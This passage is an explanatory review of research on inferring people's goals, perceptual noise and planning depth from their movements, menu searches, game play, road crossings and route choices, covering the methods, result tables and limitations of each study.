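Suppose a person reaches for a cup in a dim kitchen. She has only a rough impression of where the cup and her hand are, and her arm doesn't move exactly as she intends. Stronger movements vary more, and people judge large distances less precisely than small ones. Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics of the Human Sensorimotor System*, treat her task as a POMDP. She estimates the state from her percepts and then picks the muscle commands with the lowest expected cost. (A cost is a negative reward, and inverse optimal control is the engineers' name for estimating costs from behaviour, much as IRL estimates rewards.)

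A researcher who records the movement has a second inference problem, which is to estimate the person's costs, and perhaps the noise in her senses, from the path of her hand. This problem contains the first one. To judge how probable the path is under some assumed costs and noise, the researcher must work out what a person with those costs and that noise would have believed and done at each moment. The researcher knows where her hand was but not what she saw or what she told her muscles to do, so her beliefs must be inferred too.

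Schultheis and colleagues took the noise as given and estimated only the costs. Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems*, estimated both. They write the cost of a reach as

cost = (final distance from target)² + c_v × (final speed)² + c_a × sum of (joint torques)²

Here c_v is how much the person cares about bringing her hand to a stop, and c_a is how much she dislikes effort. The other two unknowns are σ_m, the noise in her movements, and σ_o, the noise in her perception.

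### From a recorded movement to a likelihood

The method starts with a guess at the four unknowns and calculates how probable the recorded movement would be if the guess were right.

The first step is to linearise. The position of a hand depends on the angles of the shoulder and elbow in a complicated, curved way, which makes an exact solution infeasible. Any smooth curve looks straight close up, so the method replaces the true equations with straight-line approximations around the recorded movement, and the costs with quadratic ones. The person's best way of updating her estimate and acting on it then takes a simple form, leaving out some constants:

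new estimate = predicted state + K × (percept − expected percept)

command = −L × estimate

K is the weight she gives to a new percept, and it shrinks as her senses get noisier. L is how strongly she corrects an error, and it shrinks as the penalty on effort grows. The method also uses the maximum causal entropy approach described earlier to allow extra randomness in her commands.

The second step is to track her belief. The researcher starts with a probability distribution over her estimate and uses the two rules to predict where her hand will go next and what she will believe when it gets there. The researcher then updates the distribution once the recording shows where the hand went. If it went further left than predicted, for instance, she probably thought the cup was further left.

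The third step is to compute the likelihood. At each moment, the method gives a probability for the hand's next position, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole movement:

p(x₁, …, x_T | θ) = p(x₁ | θ) × Π p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ, θ)

Here x is the position and motion of the arm, and θ is the four unknowns. Each factor depends on the whole movement so far, because the person's current belief depends on her earlier percepts. The computer then adjusts θ to make the movement more probable and repeats the calculation until the probability stops increasing. In Straub and colleagues' tests, this took 0.5 to 2.5 minutes on a single processor core.

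The method's approximations assume that the person's belief has a single peak, like a bell curve. Someone who thinks the coffee is in either the left or the right cupboard has a belief with two peaks, and the closest single-peaked belief may be centred between the cupboards, where she doesn't expect any coffee. Straub and colleagues expect inaccurate results in such cases.

### Poor eyesight or reluctance to move

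Perceptual noise and dislike of effort are difficult to tell apart because both can make a person respond weakly. Suppose two people each use a cursor to follow a dot on a screen. Both expect the dot to jump left or right, typically by about 10 mm, and it jumps 10 mm to the right. The first person sees poorly but doesn't mind moving, so she moves the cursor all the way to where she thinks the dot is. The second sees better but dislikes effort, so at each step she covers only 62.5 per cent of the distance she thinks remains.

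| | Sees poorly, moves freely | Sees better, avoids effort |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in each percept (standard deviation) | 10 mm | 5 mm |
| Average position after one step | 5.0 mm | 5.0 mm |
| Average position after two steps | 6.7 mm | 7.4 mm |
| Variation in the first step (standard deviation) | 5.0 mm | 2.5 mm |

After one step, the two people are in the same place on average, so their average position doesn't distinguish them. The second step helps, and so does the variation between repeated trials, because a person who sees poorly sometimes goes too far and sometimes barely moves. But unsteady hands would also add variation. The method therefore needs many whole movements and a realistic model of each source of noise.

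### A detour towards the light

A detour raises the same question as a weak response. If a person crosses a dark room by way of the window, she may like being near the window, or she may want to see where she is. The student in the food-truck experiment also went out of his way to look at something, but a building either hid the far parking spot or it didn't. In Straub and colleagues' version, vision gets gradually worse with distance from a light:

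noise in percept = σ × (horizontal distance from the light)

With σ = 0.2, a person misjudges her position by about 1 unit when she is 5 units from the light, and by about 0.2 units when she is 1 unit away. She has to finish at a target, and every movement takes effort. A parameter c sets how much she likes being near the light for its own sake.

Straub and colleagues simulated a person with σ = 0.2 and c = 0, who has no liking for the light. She first moves towards it, away from the target, and goes to the target once she has a better idea of where she is. From 100 such paths, their method recovered values close to the true σ and c. A standard maximum causal entropy method, which doesn't model perception, found the target correctly but wrongly assigned her a preference for the part of the room near the light. An assistant that made this mistake might lead her to the window when switching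 on a lamp would help her more.

The method did less well across 100 simulated people with different values of σ, c and the target's position. It estimated σ fairly accurately, while the standard method failed to estimate it. But the two methods were about equally good at estimating c, and the standard one located the target more precisely. Straub and colleagues' simulations suggest that c is hard to estimate because someone who already goes to the light in order to see takes almost the same path whether or not she also likes it there.

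### Tests on simulated and real movements

For the main tests, Straub and colleagues simulated 100 people with different costs and noise in each of four tasks, with 50 movements per person. The table gives the median error as a fraction of the true value, so 0.11 means a typical estimate was 11 per cent too high or too low.

| Task | Their method | Method without a model of perception |
|---|---|---|
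| Reaching with a two-jointed arm | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Walking to a target | 0.31 | 1.99 |
| Swinging a pendulum upright | 0.12 | 2.21 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.41 | 3.82 |

Reaching and walking are described as human tasks, but all of the data come from simulated people who follow the kind of model that the method assumes. The results show that the calculation works and that leaving out perception makes it perform worse, but not that real people move this way.

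Schultheis and colleagues found that the details of the noise also affect how accurately costs can be inferred. When they inferred the costs of simulated reaches, their average error on a logarithmic scale was 0.027. It rose to 1.766 when the method left out the growth of noise with the strength of a movement, and to 0.702 when it used constant noise equal to the true average. They then applied the method to recordings of a rhesus monkey reaching for targets. Movements simulated with the inferred costs looked much like the monkey's, but there was no separate measurement of the monkey's costs to compare with the inferred ones.

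*Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) infers costs from people's reaching movements. It finds that people consistently avoid large accelerations and steady the hand at the end. It also warns that when a model predicts movements badly, many combinations of costs fit them about equally badly, so the inferred costs mean little.

### Following a blob with a mouse

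The best evidence from people comes from a task for which the participants' visual noise had been measured separately. Straub and Rothkopf (2022), in *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, reanalysed data from three people who had used a mouse to follow a blurry blob moving randomly on a screen. The blob came in six widths, and the wider ones had less contrast and were harder to see. The three people had also taken a conventional vision test with the same blobs, in which they repeatedly chose between two positions.

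Straub and Rothkopf compared four models. The simplest includes only noisy perception, so it can explain tracking errors only as errors in seeing. The second adds variability in the person's movements, and the third adds a penalty for effort. The fourth also allows for the person having false beliefs about how the blob moves.

The fullest model fitted all three people best. Under this model, two of them also appeared to track the blob as if it tended to keep going in the same direction, which it didn't. An agent that ignored this false belief could mistake a resulting overshoot for clumsiness.

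Both the simplest and the fullest model estimated more noise for blobs that were harder to see, and for each person their estimates correlated at 0.88 or more with those from the vision test. But for the five easier blobs, the fullest model's estimates were on average 2.39 times those from the vision test, and the simplest model's were 3.46 times. For the hardest blob, the ratios were 4.40 and 5.87.

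The original article reported ratios of 1.20 and 1.73 for the easier blobs, which would have been close to agreement. In *Correction* (2024), Straub and Rothkopf explain that their code had multiplied the vision-test results by the square root of two instead of dividing by it. They say the error doesn't qualitatively change their conclusions, and the fullest model is still the closer of the two. But an agent that used that model's estimate to measure someone's eyesight would rate it less than half as sharp as the vision test suggests. They think people may partly give up on blobs they can hardly see, or may combine what they see over a longer time. They also note that conventional vision tests often disagree with one another.

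In a second dataset, three people followed a target with a finger in five conditions that differed in how erratically the target moved. Straub and Rothkopf fitted each model to four conditions and used it to predict the fifth. The fullest model predicted best and gave the most consistent estimates of visual noise, although for one person a model that left out false beliefs fitted better overall.

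Tracking also yields information quickly. In simulations, two minutes of tracking gave a range for visual noise that averaged 0.8 to 1.3 times the true value. Straub and Rothkopf compare this with an earlier simulation of conventional testing, where 800 choices, or about 20 minutes of work, gave a range of 0.6 to 1.6.

### Making the target harder to see

A researcher can often separate explanations of a person's behaviour by changing what the person can see. Suppose someone repeatedly throws a bean bag at a target 3 metres away in dim light, and the throws land at 2.7 metres on average. The thrower may expect targets to be about 2 metres away and, because she can't see well, rely partly on that expectation and underestimate the distance. Or she may judge the distance correctly but throw only 90 per cent of the way to save effort.

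The two explanations predict different throws with the lights on. If she gives 70 per cent of the weight to her eyes and 30 per cent to her expectation in dim light, her estimate is 2.7 metres. If good light raises the weight on her eyes to 95 per cent, her estimate rises to 2.95 metres, so she throws further. But if she was saving effort, she still throws 2.7 metres.

*Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (Straub, Niehues and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on simulated people. 45 trials at each of two levels of visibility were enough to estimate both a person's expectation and their dislike of effort precisely. With 90 trials at a single level, both estimates were less certain, and a higher value of one could offset a change in the other. The method relies on a person's expectations and costs staying the same when visibility changes, which would not hold for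 someone who finds it tiring to peer at a dim target.

They also analysed real data from people who threw bean bags, slid a simulated puck towards a target, or pressed with a given force. For each task they compared seven cost functions and showed the results for one example participant. The bean bag thrower overshot near targets and undershot distant ones, as someone would if they expected targets to be at about the average distance. They couldn't distinguish the cost functions using the puck data. In the force task, the inferred expectation differed greatly depending on which cost function they assumed, so anyone reporting what this participant expected would first have to justify their choice of cost function.

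### Menu search as the best policy for a limited person

When someone searches a drop-down menu for a command, each look takes time but provides information. *The Emergence of Interactive Behavior* (Chen, Bailly and colleagues, 2015) models this search using computational rationality, the hypothesis that people's behaviour is the best policy available given their limits, goals and surroundings. If a person skips a menu item, a Boltzmann model would treat the skip as noise whenever looking has a higher value. Under computational rationality, she may be right to skip the item because checking it would take more time than it saves.

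The version that later researchers used has a menu of eight items in two groups of four, where the items in a group have related meanings. The simulated user can look at any item, select the item it is looking at, or declare the target absent. Looking at an item reveals how closely its meaning relates to the target, and the time this takes is subtracted from the reward. A correct answer earns a large reward, and a wrong one incurs a large penalty. The simulated user learns which action is best in each situation by reinforcement learning over 20 million practice searches, without being given a search strategy.

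Sensible strategies can emerge from this. If a person is looking for "Print" and the first item is "Bold", the rest of that group is probably about formatting too, so she might do better to jump to the second group. Chen and colleagues' model sometimes looked at the top item and then at the fifth, where the second group begins. They also compared the model with existing findings on how a menu's length and organisation affect eye movements and search time.

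### Approximate Bayesian computation

To predict a search, the model needs values for how long each look takes and what the person can see and remember. Chen and colleagues took most of these values from earlier studies. In *Inferring Cognitive Models from Data using Approximate Bayesian Computation*, Kangasrääsiö, Athukorala and colleagues (2016) estimated them from people's click times.

They couldn't write down a likelihood as the movement researchers had done. A click after one second could follow two long looks or five short ones, in many different orders, and the model is a program that produces searches, with no formula for their probabilities. Approximate Bayesian computation gets round this by running the program many times. In its simplest form, the researcher

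1. draws values for the unknown limits from a prior distribution,
2. simulates people with those limits,
3. compares a summary of the simulated data with the same summary of the real data, and
4. keeps the values if the two are close enough.

The values that remain approximate the posterior distribution. For the menus, the summary consisted of the mean and standard deviation of the search times, and the mismatch was

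mismatch = a × (difference in means)² + b × (difference in standard deviations)

where a and b are fixed weights and the second difference ignores the sign. The choice of summary matters because the method can't learn from anything the summary leaves out.

Each simulation took about six hours because a simulated user with new limits has to learn to search again, so trying thousands of values was impractical. Kangasrääsiö and colleagues used a variant called BOLFI, which fits a smooth curve to the mismatches found so far and estimates the curve's uncertainty. It then tries values where the mismatch is likely to be small or the curve is uncertain. With 40 processor cores, 100 simulations took 20 hours.

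### What the click times revealed

The data came from 21 paid participants who searched eight-item menus as quickly as they could. An eye tracker recorded where they looked, but Kangasrääsiö and colleagues fitted the model only to the search times so that they could check it against the eye movements.

They first estimated only the duration of a look. Chen and colleagues had used 400 milliseconds, a value from another study of visual search. With that value, the model predicted that a search would take an average of 1.49 seconds, while people took an average of 0.92 seconds. The new method estimated 244 milliseconds, which gave a prediction of 0.93 seconds.

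The close match to the overall average was misleading, because the model was wrong in different ways about searches with and without the target in the menu. When the target was absent, it predicted searches four to six times as long as people's. Kangasrääsiö and colleagues therefore fitted the two kinds of search separately and added three features to the model, one at a time: a delay for confirming and clicking an item, a chance of remembering the whole menu after one look, and a chance of seeing the meanings of the items just above and below.

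| Model | Search time, target absent | Search time, target present | Looks, target absent | Looks, target present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,500 ms | 770 ms | 6.0 | 3.1 |
| With a delay for clicking | 1,300 ms | 1,000 ms | about 6 | about 3 |
| With memory as well | 570 ms | 980 ms | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| With neighbouring items as well | 640 ms | 1,000 ms | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| People | 490 ms | 970 ms | 1.9 | 2.2 |

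Adding memory to the model made the biggest difference. People could often tell at a glance that the target was missing, presumably because they had seen the menu before. The final model's estimates were 280 milliseconds for a look, 290 milliseconds for the click, a 69 per cent chance of remembering the menu, and a 93 per cent chance of seeing each neighbouring item.

The number of looks is the more convincing part of the result because the fit didn't use it. But it isn't a fully independent test, because the researchers chose some of the new features after noticing that the original model looked at too many items. The estimates also depend on what else is in the model, so a value such as "69 per cent recall" describes a person only if the rest of the model is right. Before the model included neighbouring items, the estimated chance of remembering the menu was 87 per cent. Across the four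 versions, the estimated duration of a look ranged from 170 to 290 milliseconds.

An estimate of how well a user remembers a menu may not stay accurate for long. Bailly, Duarte and colleagues, in *Modeling How Menu Search Strategies Develop with Experience*, point out that people move between scanning a menu item by item and remembering where things are, and that these strategies change with practice. An estimate based on a menu someone uses daily also won't apply to one she has never opened.

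Kangasrääsiö and colleagues also fitted the model to five individual users. Their estimated chances of remembering the menu ranged from 54 to 76 per cent. For most of the five, the individual model predicted at least three of four measures better than the group model did. Some improvement was inevitable, because two of the four were search times used to fit the individual models. The model did worst with a user who looked at more items when the target was missing (3.1) than when it was there (2.7), possibly because this person was unusually careful before giving up. Such differences matter when designing or adapting an interface, since larger text might help someone who sees few items at a glance, while someone who relies on memory needs the menu to stay the same.

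The model did not help identify the order in which people look at menu items. When Kangasrääsiö and colleagues trained the original model three more times, none of the simulated users made the jump to the fifth item that stands out in the human data. Several search orders are probably almost equally good, and the learning process arrives at one of them largely by chance. Assuming that a person follows the best policy given her limits may therefore leave much of her behaviour undetermined.

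### Whether free limits can explain anything

If a researcher can choose a person's limits freely, almost any behaviour will be optimal under some set of limits. A person who gives up on a menu after one look may have a superb memory, wide peripheral vision or little interest in being right. Each time the model fails, the researcher can add another limit, and the fit will improve even if the person doesn't have that limit. Straub, Niehues and colleagues partly accept this criticism. They describe their method as finding the assumptions under which the behaviour would have been optimal, and don't claim that people are optimal. A good fit is therefore not evidence that people optimise.

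Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, agree with Armstrong and Mindermann that the researcher has to assume something about the person. They recommend explicitly dividing a model into parts that the researcher fixes and parts that the data determine. In the menu study, the fixed part includes the goal. Participants were told to find an item quickly, and the model assumes that they wanted to. These experiments succeeded in estimating people's limits in large part because the researchers knew what people were trying to do, which an assistant in someone's home often won't know.

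The main reply to the objection is that researchers can measure many limits separately. An eye tracker shows how long people look at things, and a vision test shows how much detail they can see. In the menu experiment, neighbouring items were close enough to fall together within the sharpest part of a person's vision, so it was at least physically possible to read two or three at once. These measurements restrict the model before researchers use any search times.

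These limits don't always transfer from one task to another, as the 400-millisecond look and the ratio of 2.39 in the blob experiment both show. We also can't directly measure how much someone dislikes effort or cares about a wrong answer, the way an eye tracker measures gaze. The better test of such limits is to fit the model in one setting and use it to predict behaviour in another.

People with different perceptual limits can take the same time to read one menu layout but different times to read another. Suppose one person reads a menu of nine items one at a time, spending 150 milliseconds on each, while another takes in three items per look and spends 450 milliseconds on each look. Both need 1,350 milliseconds to read the menu. If a designer spaces the items so far apart that nobody can read two at once, the first person still needs about 1,350 milliseconds, but the second now needs 4,050.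 A researcher could therefore tell the two people apart by timing them on the spaced menu.

The studies differ in how far they go towards such a test. Chen and colleagues compared their model with findings from menus that varied in length and organisation, with limits taken largely from the literature. Straub and Rothkopf predicted the results of a condition they had left out when fitting their model. Kangasrääsiö and colleagues used only eight-item menus, so their estimates of memory and peripheral vision still need to be tested on a new layout.

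### Faster inference and richer simulated users

Testing many models used to take too long, because fitting one version of the menu model took 16 to 37 hours on up to 100 processor cores. Newer methods do most of the computation in advance by training a neural network on simulated data.

Straub, Niehues and colleagues train a neural network that takes a person's limits, costs and latest percept and returns her best action. The researcher therefore doesn't have to work out the best action again for every guess about her limits and costs. Training took ten minutes. The researcher still infers the limits and costs by ordinary Bayesian methods, but this takes about ten seconds for 60 trials.

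*Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (Huang, Schumacher and colleagues, 2026) replaces the researcher's calculation with a neural network, CogFormerV2, which estimates a person's limits from her behaviour. It works with models of quick decisions, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold and then responds. The threshold represents her caution, and the speed at which evidence builds up represents how easy she finds the decision. Earlier networks of this kind handled one model each. CogFormerV2 trained for about a day on a single graphics processor and covers more than 14.6 billion model variants, which differ in which quantities the researcher estimates and which features of the experiment affect them.

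Covering this range reduces accuracy only slightly. For the most common type of model, the typical error was 0.054, compared with 0.046 for a network trained on one variant alone. When Huang and colleagues applied the system to real data from three experiments, the fitted models reproduced people's response times with average errors of 15 to 110 milliseconds. Some limits can't be identified even with a fast method. In a model of how attention affects choice, neither CogFormerV2's summaries of the data nor a network built for the purpose could reliably recover how much people discount an option they aren't looking at, because the experiment didn't contain that information. A fast method makes it practical to discover such gaps in simulation before recruiting participants.

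Once a researcher has estimated people's limits, a simulated user with those limits can test an interface design before it is built. In *Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Optimization via Priors Learned from User Models*, Liao, Belo and colleagues (2025) apply user models to tuning an interface for a real person. They aim to start from an informed guess and need less of that person's time.

Early simulated users worked only in settings that someone had described by hand, such as a list of menu items with their meanings. *CR-Eyes* (Lorenz, Konzack and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated user to play Atari video games directly from the pixels on the screen. It has limited vision and must learn where to look while learning to play. Its scores and the areas it looked at overall were similar to people's, but its eye movements followed a systematically different sequence. A designer could use such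 a model to predict whether players will notice something on the screen, but should be more careful about using it to predict when they will notice it.

A designer can also ask a language model to act as a user, which requires no model of vision or memory. *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces* (2026) notes that this depends on language models simulating users accurately, and cites several studies in which their ratings, responses and assessments didn't match people's. This may be because a language model doesn't get tired eyes or forget where a command was. Simulated users built on computational rationality are designed to have such limits, and researchers have applied them to typing, menu navigation and selecting objects in virtual reality. They are narrower than language models because someone has to specify the limits and the goal for each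 new task.

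## How far ahead people plan on roads and routes

A driver at a junction can take a motorway or a road that leads through a slow town and then along the coast. She takes the motorway. She may not care for the coast, or she may like it but not have thought past the slow streets at the start. Her choice is the same in both cases, but an assistant should leave her alone in the first and mention the coast road in the second.

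Changing how far away the outcome is can help tell the two explanations apart. Suppose a diversion takes traffic round the town, so that the coast begins just after the junction. A short-sighted driver who likes the sea will now go that way, while a driver who doesn't care for it will still take the motorway. An agent that only sees the driver at the original junction must assume something about how many steps ahead she works out consequences (her planning depth) before it can infer what she likes.

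### Cutting off the future or discounting it

A modeller can represent a person who neglects the future by giving her a low discount factor γ:

value = r₀ + γ × r₁ + γ² × r₂ + γ³ × r₃ + …

Or the modeller can let her look only h steps ahead and ignore the rest:

value = r₀ + γ × r₁ + … + γ^(h−1) × r_(h−1)

As an invented example, suppose each of three steps through the town has a reward of −1, the coast gives a single reward on the fourth step, and the motorway has a total reward of 0. One driver looks three steps ahead without discounting, while another considers the whole trip and discounts future rewards with γ = 0.5.

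| Reward for reaching the coast | Value of the coast road, looking 3 steps ahead | Value of the coast road, discounting by half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −3 | −0.5 |
| 20 | −3 | 0.75 |
| 100 | −3 | 10.75 |

Both drivers take the motorway if the coast is worth 10. If it is worth 20, the discounting driver changes roads, but no reward on the fourth step is large enough to change the route of the driver who looks three steps ahead. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, prove that no constant discount factor can reproduce a cut-off, because the powers of γ shrink but never reach zero. A driver who looks only a few steps ahead may also change her mind along the way as new outcomes come into range. A hyperbolic discounter might do the same, but a driver with a constant γ would not.

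### One reward and a depth for each situation

A person's planning depth also changes with the situation. Kim and colleagues cite experiments in which people planned less far ahead under time pressure and stopped exploring a plan once they encountered a large loss. Their method therefore infers one reward per person and a planning depth that depends on the situation.

It builds on adversarial IRL, which trains two neural networks against each other. One is a policy that produces behaviour, and the other learns to distinguish that behaviour from the person's. The second network's scores for the actions serve as the reward that the policy learns to maximise. Standard adversarial IRL does not limit how far ahead the policy's rewards count.

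In the first stage of the new method, four policies share one reward but learn with different depths. A policy of depth h adds up the actual rewards over h steps and relies on a learned estimate for everything later, much as a chess player works out a few moves and then judges the position at a glance. In the second stage, the reward and the four policies stay fixed, and a further network, the router, learns how much weight each depth should get in each situation:

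P(action | situation) = Σ P(depth h | situation) × P(action | situation, depth h)

The router is fitted to maximise the probability of the person's recorded actions. All four policies share a reward, so the model treats any variation the router introduces as a change in how far ahead the person plans, never as a change in what she wants.

Kim and colleagues applied this to two computer games. In the pedestrian game, 52 people used the keyboard to move a figure up a map across several roads within 30 seconds. A collision ended the round and lost the player 100, 500 or 1,000 points, depending on the colour of the car. The four depths were 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps, and the figure typically crosses one lane in two or three steps. In the highway game, which came from an earlier study, 47 people drove along a three-lane road among 35 other cars and scored more the faster they went. The depths in this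 game ranged from 12 to 24 steps, or 2.4 to 4.8 seconds, and 72 per cent of rounds ended in a crash.

### How well the model predicts

The researchers held out 8 of the 40 shared maps and 4 of the 22 traffic scenarios, and tested how often each model's most probable action matched the participant's.

| Model | Pedestrian game | Highway game |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 0.549 | 0.629 |
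| One depth for everything | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| A mix of depths, fixed for each round | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| A mix of depths that varies with the situation | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Direct imitation, with no reward or planning | 0.689 | 0.794 |

In the pedestrian game, most of the gain over standard adversarial IRL comes from simply limiting the depth. In the highway game, about half of the gain comes from letting the depth vary with the situation. The model with a fixed mix has as many parameters as the full model, so size alone doesn't explain the difference between them.

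Accuracy is a weak test in the highway game, because participants kept the same speed and lane 79.4 per cent of the time. A model that always predicted no change would be as accurate as direct imitation and more accurate than every model that learns a reward. Kim and colleagues also scored each model by the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the action the participant took, where lower is better. The full model scored 1.58 in the pedestrian game and 1.51 in the highway game. Standard adversarial IRL did far worse, at 15.7 and 4.4. But giving all five actions equal probability would score 1.61, so the full model must sometimes give a high probability to the wrong action.

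The learned reward differs from a record of what people did. Kim and colleagues divided the pedestrian game into ten kinds of situation, according to whether the figure was on a road and how close the nearest car was. The reward favoured moving up over staying still in all ten, although participants stayed still more often in six. In the model, therefore, participants sometimes waited because they were planning ahead, not because they preferred standing still. The rewards from the new method and from standard adversarial IRL correlated at about 0.75 in the pedestrian game and 0.86 in the highway game, so changing the planner altered the predicted behaviour more than the inferred preferences.

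### Depth, anxiety and impulsivity

If the inferred depth reflects something real about a person, it might be related to other measures of that person. Kim and colleagues tested whether anxiety was related to how much a participant's depth varied across situations, and whether motor impulsivity, a tendency to act without thinking, was related to how much the depth changed near a vehicle. In the table, p is the probability of a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if the two measures were unrelated.

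| Measure of depth | Trait | Game | Correlation | After allowing for game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation across situations | Anxiety | Pedestrian | −0.295 (p = 0.033) | −0.225 (p = 0.108) |
| Change near a vehicle | Motor impulsivity | Pedestrian | −0.175 (p = 0.214) | −0.245 (p = 0.080) |
| Change near a vehicle | Motor impulsivity | Highway | +0.290 (p = 0.048) | +0.423 (p = 0.003) |

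These correlations are weak. A correlation of −0.295 accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in participants' ranks, and the strongest correlation in the table accounts for about 18 per cent.

The impulsivity correlations also have opposite signs in the two games. Kim and colleagues point out that the typical participant's inferred planning depth fell near a vehicle in the pedestrian game and rose in the highway game, so in both games the usual change was larger in more impulsive people. That explains the signs, but not why impulsive drivers should plan further ahead when they come up behind a car.

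The anxiety result depends on how long the router trains. When the researchers stopped training once predictions on held-out data no longer improved, the correlation was −0.082, close to zero. The −0.295 comes from a longer run, whose length they chose partly because it made the depth measures more consistent. They also simulated participants whose mix of depths was the same in every situation. The method still found more than half as much variation as it did for simulated participants whose depth varied, and this spurious variation correlated with anxiety at −0.24. Differences in people's overall mix of depths could therefore produce the anxiety result even if nobody adjusted their planning to the situation.

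The highway result has a different weakness, in that three training runs on the same data ranked the drivers quite differently by how much their depth changed near a vehicle. The average correlation between runs was only 0.20. Kim and colleagues average the runs before testing the correlation, and they warn against using inferred depth for screening or diagnosis.

### What else could look like a change of depth

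The router infers how deeply a person plans from their actions alone, assigning the depth whose policy makes those actions most likely. Near a vehicle in the pedestrian game, the two shallow policies stay still 37 per cent of the time on average, compared with 23 per cent for the two deep ones. The shallow policies step back 0.7 per cent of the time, compared with 6.8 per cent for the deep ones. If shallow and deep planning start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives shallow planning a probability of 0.61 after the person stays still once and 0.09 after they step back once.

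The model interprets waiting as short-sightedness and retreating as foresight. But someone may wait because she has looked far ahead and seen a better gap coming, or step back because she misjudged the last car and panicked. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a person whose choices only become more random near a vehicle could also seem to change planning depth.

A label such as "depth 5" describes how a policy was trained more directly than how many steps ahead it plans. The depth, h, affects only training, and none of the policies searches ahead when it chooses an action. Policies of different depths differ because their learned estimates of later reward are imperfect. With perfect estimates, they would all receive the same training signal on average.

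A mixture of four policies that differ in something other than depth might also predict better than one policy, provided a router can choose among them in each situation. Comparing the model with a mixture of four policies of equal depth that differ only by chance would show how much of the gain comes from depth. As a more direct test, Kim and colleagues suggest changing people's foresight, for example through time pressure, and checking whether the inferred depth changes with it. A live assistant would also need a faster method, since fitting the model to one participant in the pedestrian game took up to 75 hours.

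### Pedestrians who can't judge the car exactly

Someone who hesitates at a kerb may also be unsure how fast the car is coming. Kim and colleagues' model doesn't include this uncertainty, because it receives the positions and speeds of the cars as exact numbers. *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* (Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2024) instead simulates a pedestrian who sees imperfectly but has no special limit on planning depth. The simulated pedestrian learns the best crossing policy it can, given what it sees. This approach, called computational rationality, is also used in the menu-search models.

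The pedestrian judges how far away the car is from the angle between the car and the horizon. For eyes 1.6 metres above the ground, misjudging that angle by a tenth of a degree shifts the apparent position of a car 16 metres away by about 0.3 metres, and of a car 64 metres away by about 4 metres. The model combines successive glimpses by Bayesian updating into an estimate of the car's position and speed. A successful crossing then brings

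reward = 20 − 0.01 × t − c/τ

where t is the time taken and τ is the pedestrian's estimate of how soon the car would arrive. A collision brings −20. The last term represents looming, the unpleasant sight of an object growing quickly as it approaches, and c is how much the person minds it. With c = 20, stepping out 2.3 seconds ahead of a car costs 8.7, while stepping out 6.9 seconds ahead costs 2.9.

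The data came from an earlier experiment in which 20 people wearing headsets stood at a virtual zebra crossing and pressed a button when they felt safe to cross. Each person faced 14 approaching cars, for 280 trials in total. The cars started at 25 or 50 km/h, between 2.3 and 6.9 seconds away. Some kept their speed and others braked to a stop 4 or 8 metres from the person.

Wang and colleagues wanted the model to reproduce four habits of pedestrians. People are more likely to cross when the gap is longer, and for gaps of the same number of seconds, they are more likely to cross in front of a fast car than a slow one. When a nearby car is braking, they cross sooner if it was going slowly to begin with, and also if it stops further away. Only the version that gave simulated pedestrians both noisy vision and a dislike of looming reproduced all four habits.

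The readiness to cross in front of faster cars is the most interesting of these, because earlier researchers had described it as a bias. In the model it follows from noisy vision alone, without any error in how the pedestrian uses what she sees. An agent that treated it as a mistake might try to correct a sensible adaptation. Wang and colleagues say they can't fully explain why the behaviour is optimal. In their small sample, the effect of a car's speed on whether people accepted a gap fell just short of statistical significance, although other studies have found it.

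| Version of the model | Fitted numbers | Average error in mean crossing time | AIC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect vision, no dislike of looming | 0 | 2.90 s | 2,578 |
| Dislike of looming only | 20 | 0.94 s | 1,227 |
| Noisy vision only | 20 | 1.30 s | 1,215 |
| Both, fitted to each person | 40 | 0.34 s | 1,146 |
| Both, with the same values for everyone | 2 | 0.36 s | 1,098 |

The model scores better on AIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, when everyone is given the same eyesight and the same dislike of looming. Fourteen trials per person were apparently too few to justify individual estimates. The errors are for the trials used to fit the model, so they don't show how well it would predict new crossings, though a model with two fitted parameters can't overfit much.

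Wang and colleagues propose using such simulated pedestrians to test automated vehicles, and combining the model's predictions with a vehicle's sensor data so that the vehicle can anticipate who will step out. They also suggest estimating traits such as a person's attitude to risk before that person meets the vehicle, which would take more data per person than this experiment provided. Designers can use the fourth habit directly, since people should cross sooner if a vehicle stops well short of the crossing.

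The model isn't ready to be relied on for safety. At 50 km/h a car travels almost 5 metres in 0.34 seconds, and an error in average crossing times is a poor measure of how well the model predicts the rare person who steps out at the worst moment. Real participants' crossing times also varied more than the model's. The virtual cars never reacted to the pedestrian, whereas drivers and pedestrians on a real street watch each other.

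Neither study tests its explanation against the other's. In Kim and colleagues' model, a pedestrian who waits near a car is planning less far ahead, whereas in Wang and colleagues' model she is uncertain about the approaching car or repelled by it. As in the bean-bag example, better visibility would help tell the explanations apart, since it should matter much more to someone who is waiting because she can't judge the car.

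### Route preferences from 110 million trips

Planning on a road network covers far longer distances, and the agent usually has only a record of the trip. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023) treats each road segment as a state and each turn as an action, which gives an MDP with about 200 million states. IRL must solve such a problem repeatedly while searching for the reward. Rawat and Rust note that the computation in each pass normally grows with the square of the number of states, but road maps require less because a segment usually leads to fewer than ten others.

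Most of the model's 360 million parameters each adjust the reward for a single road segment. A smaller neural network calculates the rest of the reward from features such as expected travel time, surface and speed limit. Once the rewards are known, an ordinary route-finding algorithm can find the best path for any request. Training the worldwide model took the equivalent of 1.4 years on one graphics processor.

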